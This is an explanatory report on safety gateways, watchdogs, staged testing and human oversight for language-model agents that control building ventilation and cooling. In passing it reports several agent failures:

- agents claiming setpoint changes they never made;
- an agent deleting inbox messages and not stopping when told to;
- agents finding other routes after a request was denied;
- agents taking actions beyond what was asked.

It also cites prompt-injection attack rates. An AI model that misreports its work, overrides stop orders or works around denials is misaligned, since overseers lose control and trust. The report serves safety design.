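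The checks have to run outside the language model because, as Neubauer and colleagues point out, prompts alone can't enforce limits on comfort, setpoints or equipment capacity. The best evidence from real equipment comes from *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026), in which language models changed setpoints on a South Korean air-handling plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A fixed safety layer checked all 61 commands and rejected 25. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, nine would have exceeded a limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The models had to learn the limits from these rejections, so an agent that already knew them might exceed them less often. The models still reached the target humidity or temperature in 12 of 14 runs.

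### One command, step by step

Suppose the air-handling unit from the earlier example has a supply-air setpoint of 14 °C. The agent mistakes the return-air sensor for the supply-air sensor, so it infers that the unit isn't cooling enough and requests 10 °C.

The first protection is a narrow tool that lets the agent request only a supply-air setpoint for this unit, in degrees Celsius, for a stated number of minutes. A permission check outside the model adds protection by rejecting commands the agent has no authority to send. *Device Context Protocol* (2026) reports that five language models controlling a lamp sent 138 unauthorized restart commands. A permission check rejected all 138, while tool formats without one let them all through.

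The gateway then checks that the point is on a list of points the agent may write to. The list includes the supply-air setpoint but not the fan's on/off command or the smoke dampers, so the gateway would reject a write to either even if someone had misconfigured the tool.

Next comes the range limit. With a permitted range of 12 °C to 18 °C:

in-range value = min(max(request, lowest), highest) = min(max(10, 12), 18) = 12 °C

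The rate limit allows a change of at most 1 °C at a time:

new setpoint = current + min(max(in-range value − current, −1), 1) = 14 + max(−2, −1) = 13 °C

The gateway therefore writes 13 °C. It also needs a waiting time between changes, say 15 minutes, because otherwise the agent could repeat its request a second later and get 12 °C. Joo and Kim's layer combined a step limit with a waiting time, an hourly limit and a limit on total change.

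If the agent keeps asking for colder air, the setpoint stops at 12 °C. The nearly empty office on the same unit then settles at about 20.5 °C, instead of the 18.5 °C it would reach with 10 °C air. The agent is still wrong about the sensor, but its mistake now wastes some energy and leaves the office half a degree less comfortable.

A minimum run time restricts stop commands, not temperature setpoints. It protects equipment that wears out if it starts and stops too often, such as a chiller. If a chiller must run for at least 20 minutes and the agent asks to stop it after eight, the gateway can reject the request or hold it for the remaining 12 minutes. The gateway should check a held request again before acting on it, because the reason for stopping the chiller may no longer apply.

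The conflict check determines whether a person or another system is controlling the same equipment. Joo and Kim's layer checked whether a person had recently written to the plant. A building's gateway should also reject the command if an operator's override is active, the fire alarm is sounding or an optimiser is already writing to the point.

The gateway gives each accepted command an expiry time, perhaps two hours. When the command expires, the gateway releases its slot in the priority array and the schedule's setpoint applies again. To keep 13 °C for longer, the agent has to send a new command, and the gateway repeats its checks with new readings.

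After writing the value, the gateway confirms that it took effect. A reply from the controller isn't enough, because a device can accept a command without acting on it. *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a BACnet lighting test in which a device confirmed a write at priority 8 while reporting an active command at priority 2, which takes precedence. The gateway should read the setpoint actually in use, then check that the reading from a separate temperature sensor in the supply duct falls towards 13 °C.

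The gateway could also require the agent to specify in advance which sensor's reading will change. If a different sensor's reading changes, as it would here, the gateway could suspend the agent's write access to the unit and alert a technician to check the labels.

Finally, the gateway logs the request for 10 °C, the 13 °C it wrote, the limits it applied and the readings before and after. The agent's own reports are too unreliable to replace this log. In at least four of Joo and Kim's 14 runs, the model reported setpoint changes that it hadn't made. In one of those runs, it sent no command for over three hours but reported five changes, and it attributed the unchanged setpoint to the plant.

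### Altering a command or rejecting it

Raising a requested 10 °C to 13 °C makes sense if the agent is right to request cooler air but sets the temperature too low. But a value outside the range can also come from a more basic error, such as a confusion of units. Suppose the agent requests 55 °F (about 13 °C) but sends only the number 55. A gateway that treats this as 55 °C would reduce it to 18 °C and then, because of the rate limit, write 15 °C. The air would get warmer, although the agent had requested cooler air.

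A reasonable rule is for the gateway to alter requests that are slightly outside the range and reject those that are far outside it. If it rejected anything more than 3 °C outside the range, it would alter the request for 10 °C and reject the one for 55 °C. An on/off command can't be adjusted, so the gateway can only accept, delay or reject it.

The gateway should also change only the amount of an action, never its kind. *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) applied this rule in a simulated wheat field. One language model chose an action, such as watering, and a second could adjust the amount but not choose a different action. Fixed software made the last check.

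The gateway should report to the agent what it did with each command. If the agent requests 10 °C and the gateway writes 13 °C without reporting the change, the agent may plan its next step as if the setpoint were 10 °C. The *MENTOR* (2026) system blocks an unsuitable call and returns advice or corrected values so that the agent can submit a new call.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how explaining a refusal affects task completion. They gave five Qwen models customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. Four of the five completed more tasks when they were told which rule they had broken and given a hint than when they were told only that the call had not run. The largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Each task ran only once under each condition, so some of these differences may be chance. The researchers also built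 a search for a permitted alternative close to the original request. It found one for 88 of 252 refusals caused by the values in a call. For the rest, the agent would have had to work out another approach itself.

Vyas and colleagues recommend that a refusal specify which limit the command would exceed, on which equipment and by how much. Retries also need a cap. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes guardrails that pass a call, block it or return it with feedback for a limited number of attempts. In Joo and Kim's tests, the run ended after five refusals in a row.

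### Limits that depend on current conditions

A fixed range isn't enough when the same command can be safe in May and dangerous in January. Taking three quarters of the air from outdoors is reasonable in mild weather but can freeze a coil at −20 °C. The gateway can calculate the limit from current temperatures. To keep the mixed air at 5 °C or above before it reaches the heating coil:

highest outdoor share = (return air − 5) ÷ (return air − outdoor air) = (22 − 5) ÷ (22 + 20) ≈ 40%

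At 10 °C outdoors, the mixture can't fall below 5 °C, so this limit no longer matters.

A model that judges a command only from its text can't tell whether the command is safe in the current situation. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, tested four fairly small open models on 15 pairs of cases. Each pair used the same industrial command in a safe situation and an unsafe one. For example, a machine may speed up if nothing interrupts the light beam that guards it, but not if somebody has reached through the beam. Without the equipment's current readings, no model could reliably tell the cases apart, even with the safety rules. With the readings, the four models judged both cases correctly in 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the 15 pairs.

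Stronger models would probably do better with the readings, but no model can do the task without them, because the two cases in each pair have identical text and opposite correct answers. A simple program that applied the rules got all 15 pairs right. This was guaranteed, since the same rules defined the correct answers, but it shows that ordinary software can do the job once it has the rules and the readings.

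Taukoor and colleagues also tried two content filters, models that screen text for harmful requests. Llama-Guard 3 flagged only four of 35 commands with out-of-range values. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 27 of the 35, but also 26 of 49 harmless commands. A vendor's content filter therefore can't replace a gateway.

The readings must also be recent. A technician might open a unit in the seconds between the check and the write, so the gateway should read the important points again immediately before writing, and refuse the command if a reading is missing or old.

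### Checking a proposal against a physical model

Some commands pass every range limit but ask for something the building can't do. An agent might raise the supply air from 13 °C to 16 °C in permitted steps, the change that overheated the full meeting room in the earlier example. A one-line model of the room would catch it. With the room's damper already passing 80% of its maximum airflow:

highest supply temperature = room − share of maximum airflow × (room − current supply) = 21 − 0.8 × (21 − 13) = 14.6 °C

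The gateway therefore rejects any step above 14.6 °C while the room is full.

*ADMITBench* (2026) argues that in industrial plants, a correct diagnosis doesn't make the proposed action acceptable. Likewise, a building agent may be right that a unit is wasting chilled water but propose an unacceptable way to fix it, so the check has to apply to the action.

A larger model can simulate the next few hours. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a simulation first runs the proposed control actions. A checking step that relies mainly on fixed rules then approves them or sends them back with the reason, such as a breached limit or a slow recovery. Vyas and colleagues note that rule checks take almost no time but can't detect a temperature that the cooling system will never reach. Simulation can detect it but takes longer, leaving time for fewer retries. They also suggest comparing the forecast with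 what happens after the command, since a growing difference means that the model is inaccurate or the equipment is faulty.

A gateway without a model of the process it controls may protect only the machinery. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that runs a machine for coating mirrors. The machine's own control software enforces the limits, and any interlock that stops an operator's command also stops the agent's. But this safety layer has no model of the coating process, so it can't predict whether the mirror will be good. A building's gateway could similarly keep every fan and coil within its limits while a meeting room gets stuffy.

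### Watchdogs and fallback control

A gateway that only checks commands does nothing when the agent stops sending them. The gateway can handle this case with a watchdog, which is a timer that triggers a protective action unless another program keeps resetting it. If the agent makes a decision every 15 minutes, the gateway might wait 35 minutes after the last reset, long enough for two decisions, and then release the agent's setpoints.

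The gateway can crash too, so a second watchdog should run in the air-handling unit's controller. The gateway changes a counter in that controller every minute. If the counter stops for five minutes, the controller ignores the gateway's setpoint and uses its own.

A regular signal shows only that a program is running. An agent still using yesterday's temperatures could keep sending one all day, so the gateway should reset the agent's timer only when it receives a valid decision based on recent readings.

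Neubauer and colleagues also want watchdogs that use independent sensors. For example, a watchdog might end the agent's control when a room's carbon dioxide stays above 1,200 ppm for ten minutes or its temperature falls below 19 °C. It would work whether the cause was a bad command, a missing command or something unrelated to the agent.

After a watchdog acts, a fallback controller takes over. It uses conventional control logic, often the schedule and rules used before the agent was installed. It should normally change setpoints gradually, because a sudden change on 40 units at once could disrupt the chillers. Control shouldn't return to the agent automatically as soon as readings look normal, or it may keep switching between the agent and the fallback. An operator can restore the agent's control after finding the cause.

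The fallback logic also becomes outdated if nobody uses it. Staff may add a room or replace a sensor and update only the agent's description of the building. Running the building on the fallback controller for one day a month, in both summer and winter, would reveal such problems while the agent is still available.

### DeepMind's cooling system

Google applied many of these ideas to its data centres long before language model agents. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and used deep neural networks, not a language model, to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature.

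The AI system in the cloud checked each chosen action against safety limits set by the operators, and the local control system checked it against its own limits before carrying it out. The local check also protects against a fault in the cloud software or the connection. It adds less protection if both sets of limits come from the same mistaken document, so different engineers should ideally write them.

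If DeepMind's AI system broke a safety limit, control passed automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could take over at any time. DeepMind also deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings. Cooling efficiency was still about 12% better than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% better after nine months.

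These are the company's own results, and Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local system rejected an action or how often the backup took over. The system also estimated its confidence in each action and discarded those with low confidence, a safeguard that would work poorly with a language model that is confident even when it is guessing.

### Network access and minimum safeguards

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary technical advice for critical infrastructure operators who connect AI to control systems. Much of it also suits ordinary buildings. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the control network, so that the AI system doesn't need permanent access to the network. They want logs to identify the AI separately from any person or other machine. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual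 control, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass the AI.

An agent that only reads data can easily follow the advice on access, but one that writes setpoints needs a way to get its requests into the control network. The safest arrangement is probably for the gateway, inside that network, to open an outbound connection and collect waiting requests, so that nothing outside can start a connection to the building. A harmful request can still arrive this way, so the gateway has to check each one.

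Following the advice on identity also takes work, because controllers may record only the supervisory server's name when the agent's commands pass through it. The gateway then has to keep its own record of which commands came from the agent.

Neubauer and colleagues list six minimum safeguards for any language model in HVAC operations:

- answers based on trusted documents, equipment data or logs;
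- human review before anyone carries out an output that could affect safety;
- fixed safety limits outside the language model;
- a fallback controller or operator override that works without the model;
- logs of prompts, sources, outputs and overrides;
- tests of the specific task on real building data before use.

A review of prototypes found no limit-enforcing software, hard-coded fallback controllers or independent sensor watchdogs in them. Researchers have since begun to build some of these safeguards, as in Joo and Kim's safety layer.

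### Testing in stages

An owner can give an agent access to the real building gradually, because each stage of testing reveals faults that the one before it can't.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agent and gateway software | Bad decisions in many kinds of weather and faults | How real equipment behaves |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the building's type of controller | Wrong priority levels, delays and failed watchdogs | Real air, water and people |
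| Running beside the live system | Live readings, but no writing | Mislabelled points and poor proposals | How the building responds to the agent |
| Limited writing | One or a few setpoints | Feedback between the agent and the building | Rare failures and other seasons |

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers to a simulated building. NIST's *AI-Optimized Building Controls* describes a laboratory that does this with commercial control equipment. NIST tries new control methods in simulation first, then tests the most promising on real chillers and air systems, because a simulation doesn't capture everything real equipment does. CISA similarly advises starting with quick, simple tests and moving to realistic ones before connecting an AI system to live equipment.

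Testers should cause failures on purpose during these early stages. They can disconnect the agent halfway through a command, freeze a sensor's reading, send a value with the wrong unit and trigger the fire alarm. In each test, the fallback controller or the gateway should respond as designed.

An agent can be tested beside the live system at little cost and without putting anyone at risk. The agent receives live readings and proposes commands, and the gateway logs what it would have done with them. But the old controller still runs the building, so the agent's commands don't affect the readings it receives. An engineer reviewing the log might notice that the agent requested 10 °C air from a unit that was working properly, but the test wouldn't show that the agent would keep lowering the setpoint after the first change failed to move the sensor it was monitoring.

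Joo and Kim similarly had their models first work through nine tasks from the plant's records with read-only tools. In the live runs, each model could change a single setpoint, and the test software restored the original value at the end. For an office, the equivalent might be to let the agent change one supply-air setpoint, between 13 °C and 15 °C, only while an engineer is in the building.

A new version of the model restarts part of this process. Vyas and colleagues advise owners to lock the model version, record it with every decision and replay a set of past faults before accepting an update. The new model passes if the checking software accepts its proposed actions, even if it words them differently.

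### What a clean test record proves

If an agent issues no unsafe commands in 3,000 independent trials, its true rate of unsafe commands could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of 3,000 clean trials is about 5% (0.999^3,000), so the test rules out only higher rates with 95% confidence.

An agent that makes a decision every 15 minutes makes 96 a day. If 0.1% of those decisions led to an unsafe command, the agent would send one about every ten days. To show with the same confidence that it sends an unsafe command less than once in ten years, testers would need about a million trials without one, equivalent to 30 years of decisions.

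The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. Running the agent alongside the live system for a month produces about 3,000 decisions, but if the month is May, none of them tests what the agent does at −20 °C. Decisions made 15 minutes apart are also very similar, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 independent cases would.

The gateway is easier to test than the agent because it applies fixed rules. If the current setpoint is between 12 °C and 18 °C, the two formulas above can't produce a value outside that range, whatever the agent requests. An engineer can confirm this by reading the rule and testing edge cases such as 11.9, 18.1 and a missing value. *APEXA* (2026) makes the same distinction for an agent at an X-ray research facility, where five fixed checks run before any motor moves. It reports no failures in 200 tests of these checks with four language models. If the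 tests were treated as a random sample, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, but *APEXA* treats the result as a property of the code.

A proof of this kind covers only the rule as written. It doesn't show that 12 °C was the right minimum or that the temperature sensor is accurate.

### What the checks miss

Commands that are each permitted can be harmful in combination. Suppose an agent reduces the share of outdoor air in the supply from 40% to 25%, and an hour later cuts the total airflow by 30%. Each change is within its own limit, but together they leave the rooms with only 44% as much outdoor air as before.

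A gateway that judges each command separately can't detect a harmful sequence of individually legitimate commands. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) demonstrates this with four short sequences from office and banking work, such as a refund issued before the required policy check. A guard that checked one call at a time caught none of them, while one that tracked order, history and counts caught all four. Four constructed examples don't show how many harmful sequences such a guard would catch in practice.

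*Sapien* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which allows a call only if the whole sequence of calls so far fits a pattern in the policy. This suits a procedure with a fixed order, such as starting a chiller. It is harder to use for everyday control, where the next call depends on the weather. In that case, the gateway can limit the combined result of the calls, such as the total outdoor air reaching each floor or the number of times a chiller starts in a day.

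Some rules can't be written in a form that software can check. In the customer-service tests by Sankar and colleagues, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without a guard and none with one. But the formal rules covered only part of the companies' written policies. A language model that judged the conversations found policy breaches in about 6% of those with the guard, compared with 9.7% of those without it, though it may have made mistakes. Formal rules for a building leave similar gaps. For example, a temperature limit can't enforce a reasonable instruction such as "Keep the hall quiet during exams."

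Stricter rules also block useful work. In a separate test of prompt injection, Sankar and colleagues gave agents read-only access. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also reduced the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because many of those tasks required making changes. If an owner sets the limits too tightly, staff may start bypassing the gateway.

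Finally, a gateway in one building can't detect when a command is harmful only because many buildings receive it at once. If an agent manages 500 offices and starts the cooling in all of them at 14:00, each building's gateway may accept the command, but the buildings together put a sudden load on the electricity grid. The company that runs the agent needs its own limit on how many buildings can receive the same change within an hour.

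## How much authority should an agent hold in an occupied building?

An agent can reasonably hold authority over commands that are easy to reverse, slow to do harm and subject to limits that the agent can't change. An office's temperature setpoint meets these conditions, but smoke control doesn't. The main disagreement is about whether a person has to approve each command that falls between these two, such as a change to supply-air temperature or outdoor air.

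### Four positions

The cybersecurity agencies of seven countries, including CISA, are the most cautious. They write in joint guidance that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. A model may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone, and it can produce a plausible but false reading that leads an operator to run equipment unsafely. The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, since a problem can grow before operators notice it.

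In the guidance, "safety" means physical safety, so the warning about safety decisions wouldn't normally cover an office's comfort temperature. The advice on active control would cover it, but the word "limit" allows exceptions. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency also allows agents some independence. It accepts either a person in the loop, who approves actions, or a person on the loop, who watches and can step in, but it still expects human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions.

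Based on the 66 studies they reviewed, Neubauer and colleagues favour using language models in supporting roles, such as cleaning up point names, answering questions from manuals and training technicians. In their view, a language model can also explain what a model predictive controller is doing and suggest slow adjustments to it, but the conventional controller must retain final authority. They stress that this judgement reflects present evidence and could change after rigorous field tests.

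Honeywell's position, as its chief technology officer, Suresh Venkatarayalu, described it to Lichtenberg, is that operators should supervise the agents for two to three years, after which each customer can choose whether to end supervision. He thinks operators will learn to trust the system by checking the agents' alarm decisions. This approach collects evidence in the building where the agent will work. But years of supervision alone prove little, so a customer should decide at the start what results would justify ending it.

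Some suppliers argue for giving agents limited autonomy now. ProptechOS's *What is agentic building operations?* describes agents that begin by making suggestions and then receive permission to act alone, one type of action at a time. Each agent can change only certain systems, within set temperature ranges and rates of change, and operators can pause it or reverse its changes. The company doesn't specify whether a language model chooses the setpoints. It concedes that a small building with a well-tuned control system and an attentive operator would gain little from agents.

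In practice, ProptechOS and Honeywell both start with human supervision. They differ mainly on how soon it can end.

### Four levels of responsibility

In a building, the four levels of responsibility that Neubauer and colleagues use would look like this:

1. **Advice.** The model recommends a supply-air setpoint, and an operator decides whether to enter it.
2. **Drafting.** The model writes something, such as control code or a report, and a person reviews it before use.
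3. **Low-risk commands.** The model changes something like a comfort setpoint without asking first.
4. **High-risk commands.** The model acts without asking where safety is at stake, for example by starting emergency ventilation or shutting down a boiler in an emergency.

None of the 66 studies gave a model authority over high-risk commands. Four studies gave a model authority over low-risk commands, and at least two of those used only simulation. None of the four included a formal safety analysis. The Yokohama office trial isn't one of the four because operators checked its settings.

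Neubauer and colleagues want designers to choose the level deliberately rather than let it depend on how someone happened to connect the software. The same command, such as a cool night setting or a larger share of outdoor air, can belong to different levels in different buildings and seasons, so an owner has to assign a level to a command under stated conditions, such as "outdoor air above 10 °C and nobody sleeping in the building".

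### Does independent protection make mistakes tolerable?

ProptechOS treats the building management system's safety logic as the final safeguard, and Venkatarayalu similarly relies on Honeywell's conventional controls. This reasoning is sound for hazards that a separate device can detect, such as a freezing coil. But an owner should count a protection as independent only if it has its own sensor and still works when the management system fails.

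Safety devices can protect equipment and still leave people without a service. Suppose an agent's commands trip a freezestat once a month during a five-month winter, and staff need two hours to restart the fan each time. The equipment is undamaged, but the rooms lose ten hours of ventilation over the winter.

Independent protection against a particular hazard is therefore a reason to give an agent more authority where that hazard is the concern, but not over the whole building. A freezestat makes it safer to let an agent adjust outdoor air on a cold day, but it doesn't protect the people in the room if the agent brings in too little.

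### Does human approval work?

Approval works poorly when people have to give it often. The best evidence comes from studies of people supervising coding and office agents, and there seems to be no comparable test with building operators. Operators know their equipment better than most people in these studies know theirs, but may face more interruptions.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a trip budget.

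People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of those that went beyond the request. Many of these approvals were for one fairly harmless phone call to an airport, but the figure is still 32% without it. Participants spent about eight seconds on each action. Eighteen requests are probably too few to cause much fatigue, so many participants may have thought the extra actions were helpful. A building agent asked to cool one meeting room could similarly get approval for a new schedule for the whole floor.

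Another group set rules in advance, and 60% of the excessive actions went ahead. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. They had nothing at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes, so real supervisors might be more careful. The result still suggests that a rule protects a building only if it decides in advance what the agent may do, as "never below 12 °C" does and "ask me about low temperatures" doesn't.

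People probably become worse at catching dangerous actions as they review more requests in a session. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. In a test by Anthropic, described second-hand by the software website Hyrax, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they caught fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer caught 89% and missed 116 commands. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

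If building operators did equally badly, a person who had already handled 50 setpoint requests would stop only one harmful request in 20.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The study warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue, not growing trust. This is a serious problem for any plan that gives an agent more autonomy as its record improves, because an operator who approves 500 setpoint changes without reading them adds 500 successes to that record. Owners should judge the agent by what happened in the rooms and how often the gateway had to intervene, not by its approval rate.

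Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, connect such findings to decades of research on automation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. People are also more likely to agree with a suggestion if they see it before forming their own opinion. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, so they are least prepared when it fails.

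Alarms create a similar problem. At least nine in ten security alarms at Nvidia's headquarters were false, so an operator who dismissed every one unread would usually have been right. If an agent's approval requests went into the same queue, operators would probably dismiss them unread too.

Some changes could make approval more useful:

- **Ask less often.** The operator approves a plan for the day, such as supply air between 13 °C and 15 °C, and the gateway enforces it. Hyrax reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may read plans more carefully, although plans may also contain more to object to.
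- **Show the effect.** *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically, and 31 involved requests that showed a command but not what it would do. "The meeting room will reach 22.4 °C" is more useful to an operator than a point name and the number 16.
- **Test the reviewer.** The software occasionally inserts a bad proposal that the gateway would block anyway, and records whether the operator rejects it. An owner then knows how much protection approval really provides.
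- **Protect people's skills.** Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue. Operators could also diagnose some faults themselves before seeing the agent's answer.

Operators can supervise an agent without approving each command. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt agents more often. A building operator working this way would let routine changes through but watch temperatures and step in when something looked odd. This works only if someone is watching and the harm develops slowly enough for them to notice.

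### What does withholding authority cost?

Even a correct recommendation saves no energy unless someone acts on it. ProptechOS says that owners never act on most of the faults that diagnostic software finds, because someone has to do the work by hand. The company cites no study and sells a product to address the problem, but the problem is plausible in a building with few staff. Honeywell's agents identified energy savings at Nvidia's headquarters, but those savings were also still unrealised when the product launched.

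Suppose a manager keeps the ventilation on for a Friday evening event and forgets to restore the schedule. At 20:00 the agent notices that the building is empty and recommends switching off a 10-kilowatt fan. If nobody reads the message until 8:00 on Monday, the fan uses another 600 kilowatt-hours, which costs $90 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Letting the agent restore the normal schedule would save that money, and the risk is small if a carbon dioxide sensor or a button on the wall can turn the fan back on.

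Requiring an operator's approval can also leave occupants uncomfortable for longer. If 20 people complain about a hot room at 14:00 and the operator approves the change at 16:00, they will have spent a combined 40 hours in discomfort that the agent might have relieved sooner.

But a timer and an occupancy sensor could also have switched off the fan. Owners who deny a language model authority give up only the improvement it would make over the best conventional control, which is much smaller than the improvement it would make in a neglected building. Conventional optimisers already save energy in real buildings. CISA advises owners to check whether an established technology meets their needs before they choose a newer and more complex one.

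For many faults, the agent doesn't need control of the equipment. A technician has to fix a stuck damper, so permission to send a work order provides most of the benefit. Write access is most justified for frequent small adjustments, which no operator has time to make by hand.

### Would better models change the answer?

Better models would reduce harm, but by less than they reduce errors, because operators may check their proposals less carefully. Suppose today's agent makes a harmful proposal once in 100 decisions and an attentive operator catches half of them, so that one decision in 200 does harm. If a new model makes a harmful proposal once in 1,000 decisions, the operator may relax and catch only 5% of them, so that about one decision in 1,050 does harm. Harm would then fall about fivefold, even though the model makes a tenth as many harmful proposals.

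Some mistakes come from poor records rather than weak reasoning. No model can determine what a sensor measures from an ambiguous name alone, but a better model may be more likely to detect the ambiguity. That would be an improvement, but the owner would need to verify it in buildings with poor records.

Neubauer and colleagues accept that better models and safety software could eventually make more independent roles viable, but only after rigorous field testing, "not model capability alone". They also want designers to specify in advance which safety tests an agent must pass before it moves to a higher level of autonomy. With such tests, nobody would have to guess how good a new model is before giving it more authority.

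Better models would help most with comfort and energy, where people can notice and correct mistakes. They would do little to weaken the case for keeping an agent away from smoke control, because conventional equipment already does that job and a language model would add little.

### Ten building functions compared

None of the four groups has ruled on all ten functions, so most entries in the table apply a group's general advice to a particular case. "Advise" means the agent recommends a change and a person carries it out. "Approve" means the agent acts after a person agrees, and "act" means it works alone within limits. "None" means the agent has no part in the decision, although it may read data. "Unstated" means the group's published position is unclear.

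| Function | Can staff reverse it? | Speed of harm | Independent protection | Cyber agencies | Neubauer and colleagues | Honeywell, for now | ProptechOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting routine alarms | Yes, unless they miss a real one | Minutes to days | Direct alerts to staff | Advise | Advise | Act, with staff review | Act |
| Office room temperature | Yes | Hours | Room controller's limits | Approve | Approve | Approve | Act |
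| Supply-air temperature | Yes | Tens of minutes | Freezestat for the coil, none for comfort | Approve | Advise | Approve | Act |
| Share of outdoor air | The setting, but not the exposure | Tens of minutes | Freezestat and carbon dioxide alarm | Approve | Advise | Approve | Act |
| Starting and stopping chillers | Partly | Minutes | Chiller's own cutouts | Approve | Advise | Approve | Approve |
| Controller programs | Yes, with a saved copy | Seconds to months | Hardwired interlocks | Approve | Approve | Unstated | Unstated |
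| Minimum hot-water temperature | The setting, but not an infection | Days to weeks | Water heater's own limit | None | Advise | Unstated | Unstated |
| Isolation-room pressure | The setting, but not the exposure | Seconds | Monitor, which only warns | None | Advise | Unstated | Unstated |
| Releasing one door | Not once someone has entered | Seconds | Second locked door, if there is one | Approve | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
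| Smoke control | Not once smoke has spread | Seconds | Firefighters' panel | None | Advise | Unstated | Unstated |

The clearest disagreement is over how much authority an agent should have over room temperature, supply air and outdoor air. Office temperature is the best place to let an agent try independent control, because harm develops slowly and the people affected can feel it. Outdoor air needs more caution, since people often don't notice stale air and a faulty carbon dioxide sensor could fail to detect it.

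The suppliers' positions give the least detail about the functions with the most serious consequences. A buyer should get a written list of the functions that the agent can't command, and check it against the actual permissions of the agent's account.

An owner can also compare how quickly harm would occur with how quickly someone could respond. A full meeting room gets stuffy within an hour of losing its ventilation. If the only person on call needs two hours to arrive and can't restart the fan remotely, the agent shouldn't have authority to stop the fan unless a separate device would restart it.

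### Who can override the agent?

Operators, technicians and occupants all need a way to override the agent, but they need different powers. An operator should be able to stop it across the whole building. A technician needs to lock out the equipment under repair, and an occupant needs some control over the room they are in.

The stop control has to work outside the language model. Yan recounts a case in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when told to. A typed instruction is only more text for the model to interpret, whereas a switch in the gateway removes the agent's write access regardless of the model's output.

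The agent must not be able to cancel a person's override, which should stand until the operator releases it or a set time passes. The software can remind the operator that the override is still active, which deals with forgotten overrides without letting the agent decide which ones matter.

Owners may need to secure this control in the contract. CISA advises them to specify when AI features can be switched off and to keep that decision with the operator. They should also require the vendor to tell them if it discovers that its AI can give improper advice or act inappropriately.

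### What should occupants be told?

Most advice on supervising agents is about operators, but occupants have to live with what the agents do. Occupants often can't go elsewhere, and an employee or patient may have no practical way to refuse.

A short sign by the thermostat could read: "Software adjusts the temperature here between 20 °C and 24 °C. Turn this dial to change it for two hours. If the room is stuffy, call the front desk." The owner should also explain what the agent records about people. Neubauer and colleagues found that several systems use data on who is present or what occupants write about their comfort, but none of the studies tested an on-site system under real data-protection constraints.

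The dial matters more than the sign because it gives people some control without needing to persuade the agent. A range of one or two degrees would usually be enough in a shared office. The dial won't settle disagreements between colleagues, and the agent shouldn't assume that the person who complains most speaks for everyone.

Some developers have used language models to simulate occupants. Neubauer and colleagues classify this use as suitable only for research, because nobody has checked the simulated preferences against real people's physical responses. An owner shouldn't use simulated occupants to decide how cold an office may get. Complaints about air quality, illness or extreme temperatures should go straight to a person, with a copy to the agent if it needs one.

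### Withdrawing authority after a fault

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from four other countries, recommends giving agents independence in stages and taking it back after failures. It is general advice for IT systems, but most of it suits buildings. Permissions should shrink automatically when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and the agent must not be able to change its own permissions. The people who design or operate the system decide which actions need approval, so the agent can ask for help more often than they require but not less often.

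How much authority an agent should lose after a mistake depends on what caused it. Suppose the gateway has suspended an agent's access to one air-handling unit because the agent mistook one temperature sensor for another. If the cause was a wrong label and the same installer labelled 40 other units, the agent should lose access to those as well until someone has checked their labels. If the cause was a malicious message, correcting the labels won't help, and the agent should lose write access to everything it could have changed after reading the message.

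Withdrawing an agent's authority also has to block every route to the equipment. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for other ways to finish a task after a person denies a request. An agent that can no longer write the setpoint might change the schedule, with much the same effect on the room. The gateway should suspend the agent's write access to all the points that affect the same equipment.

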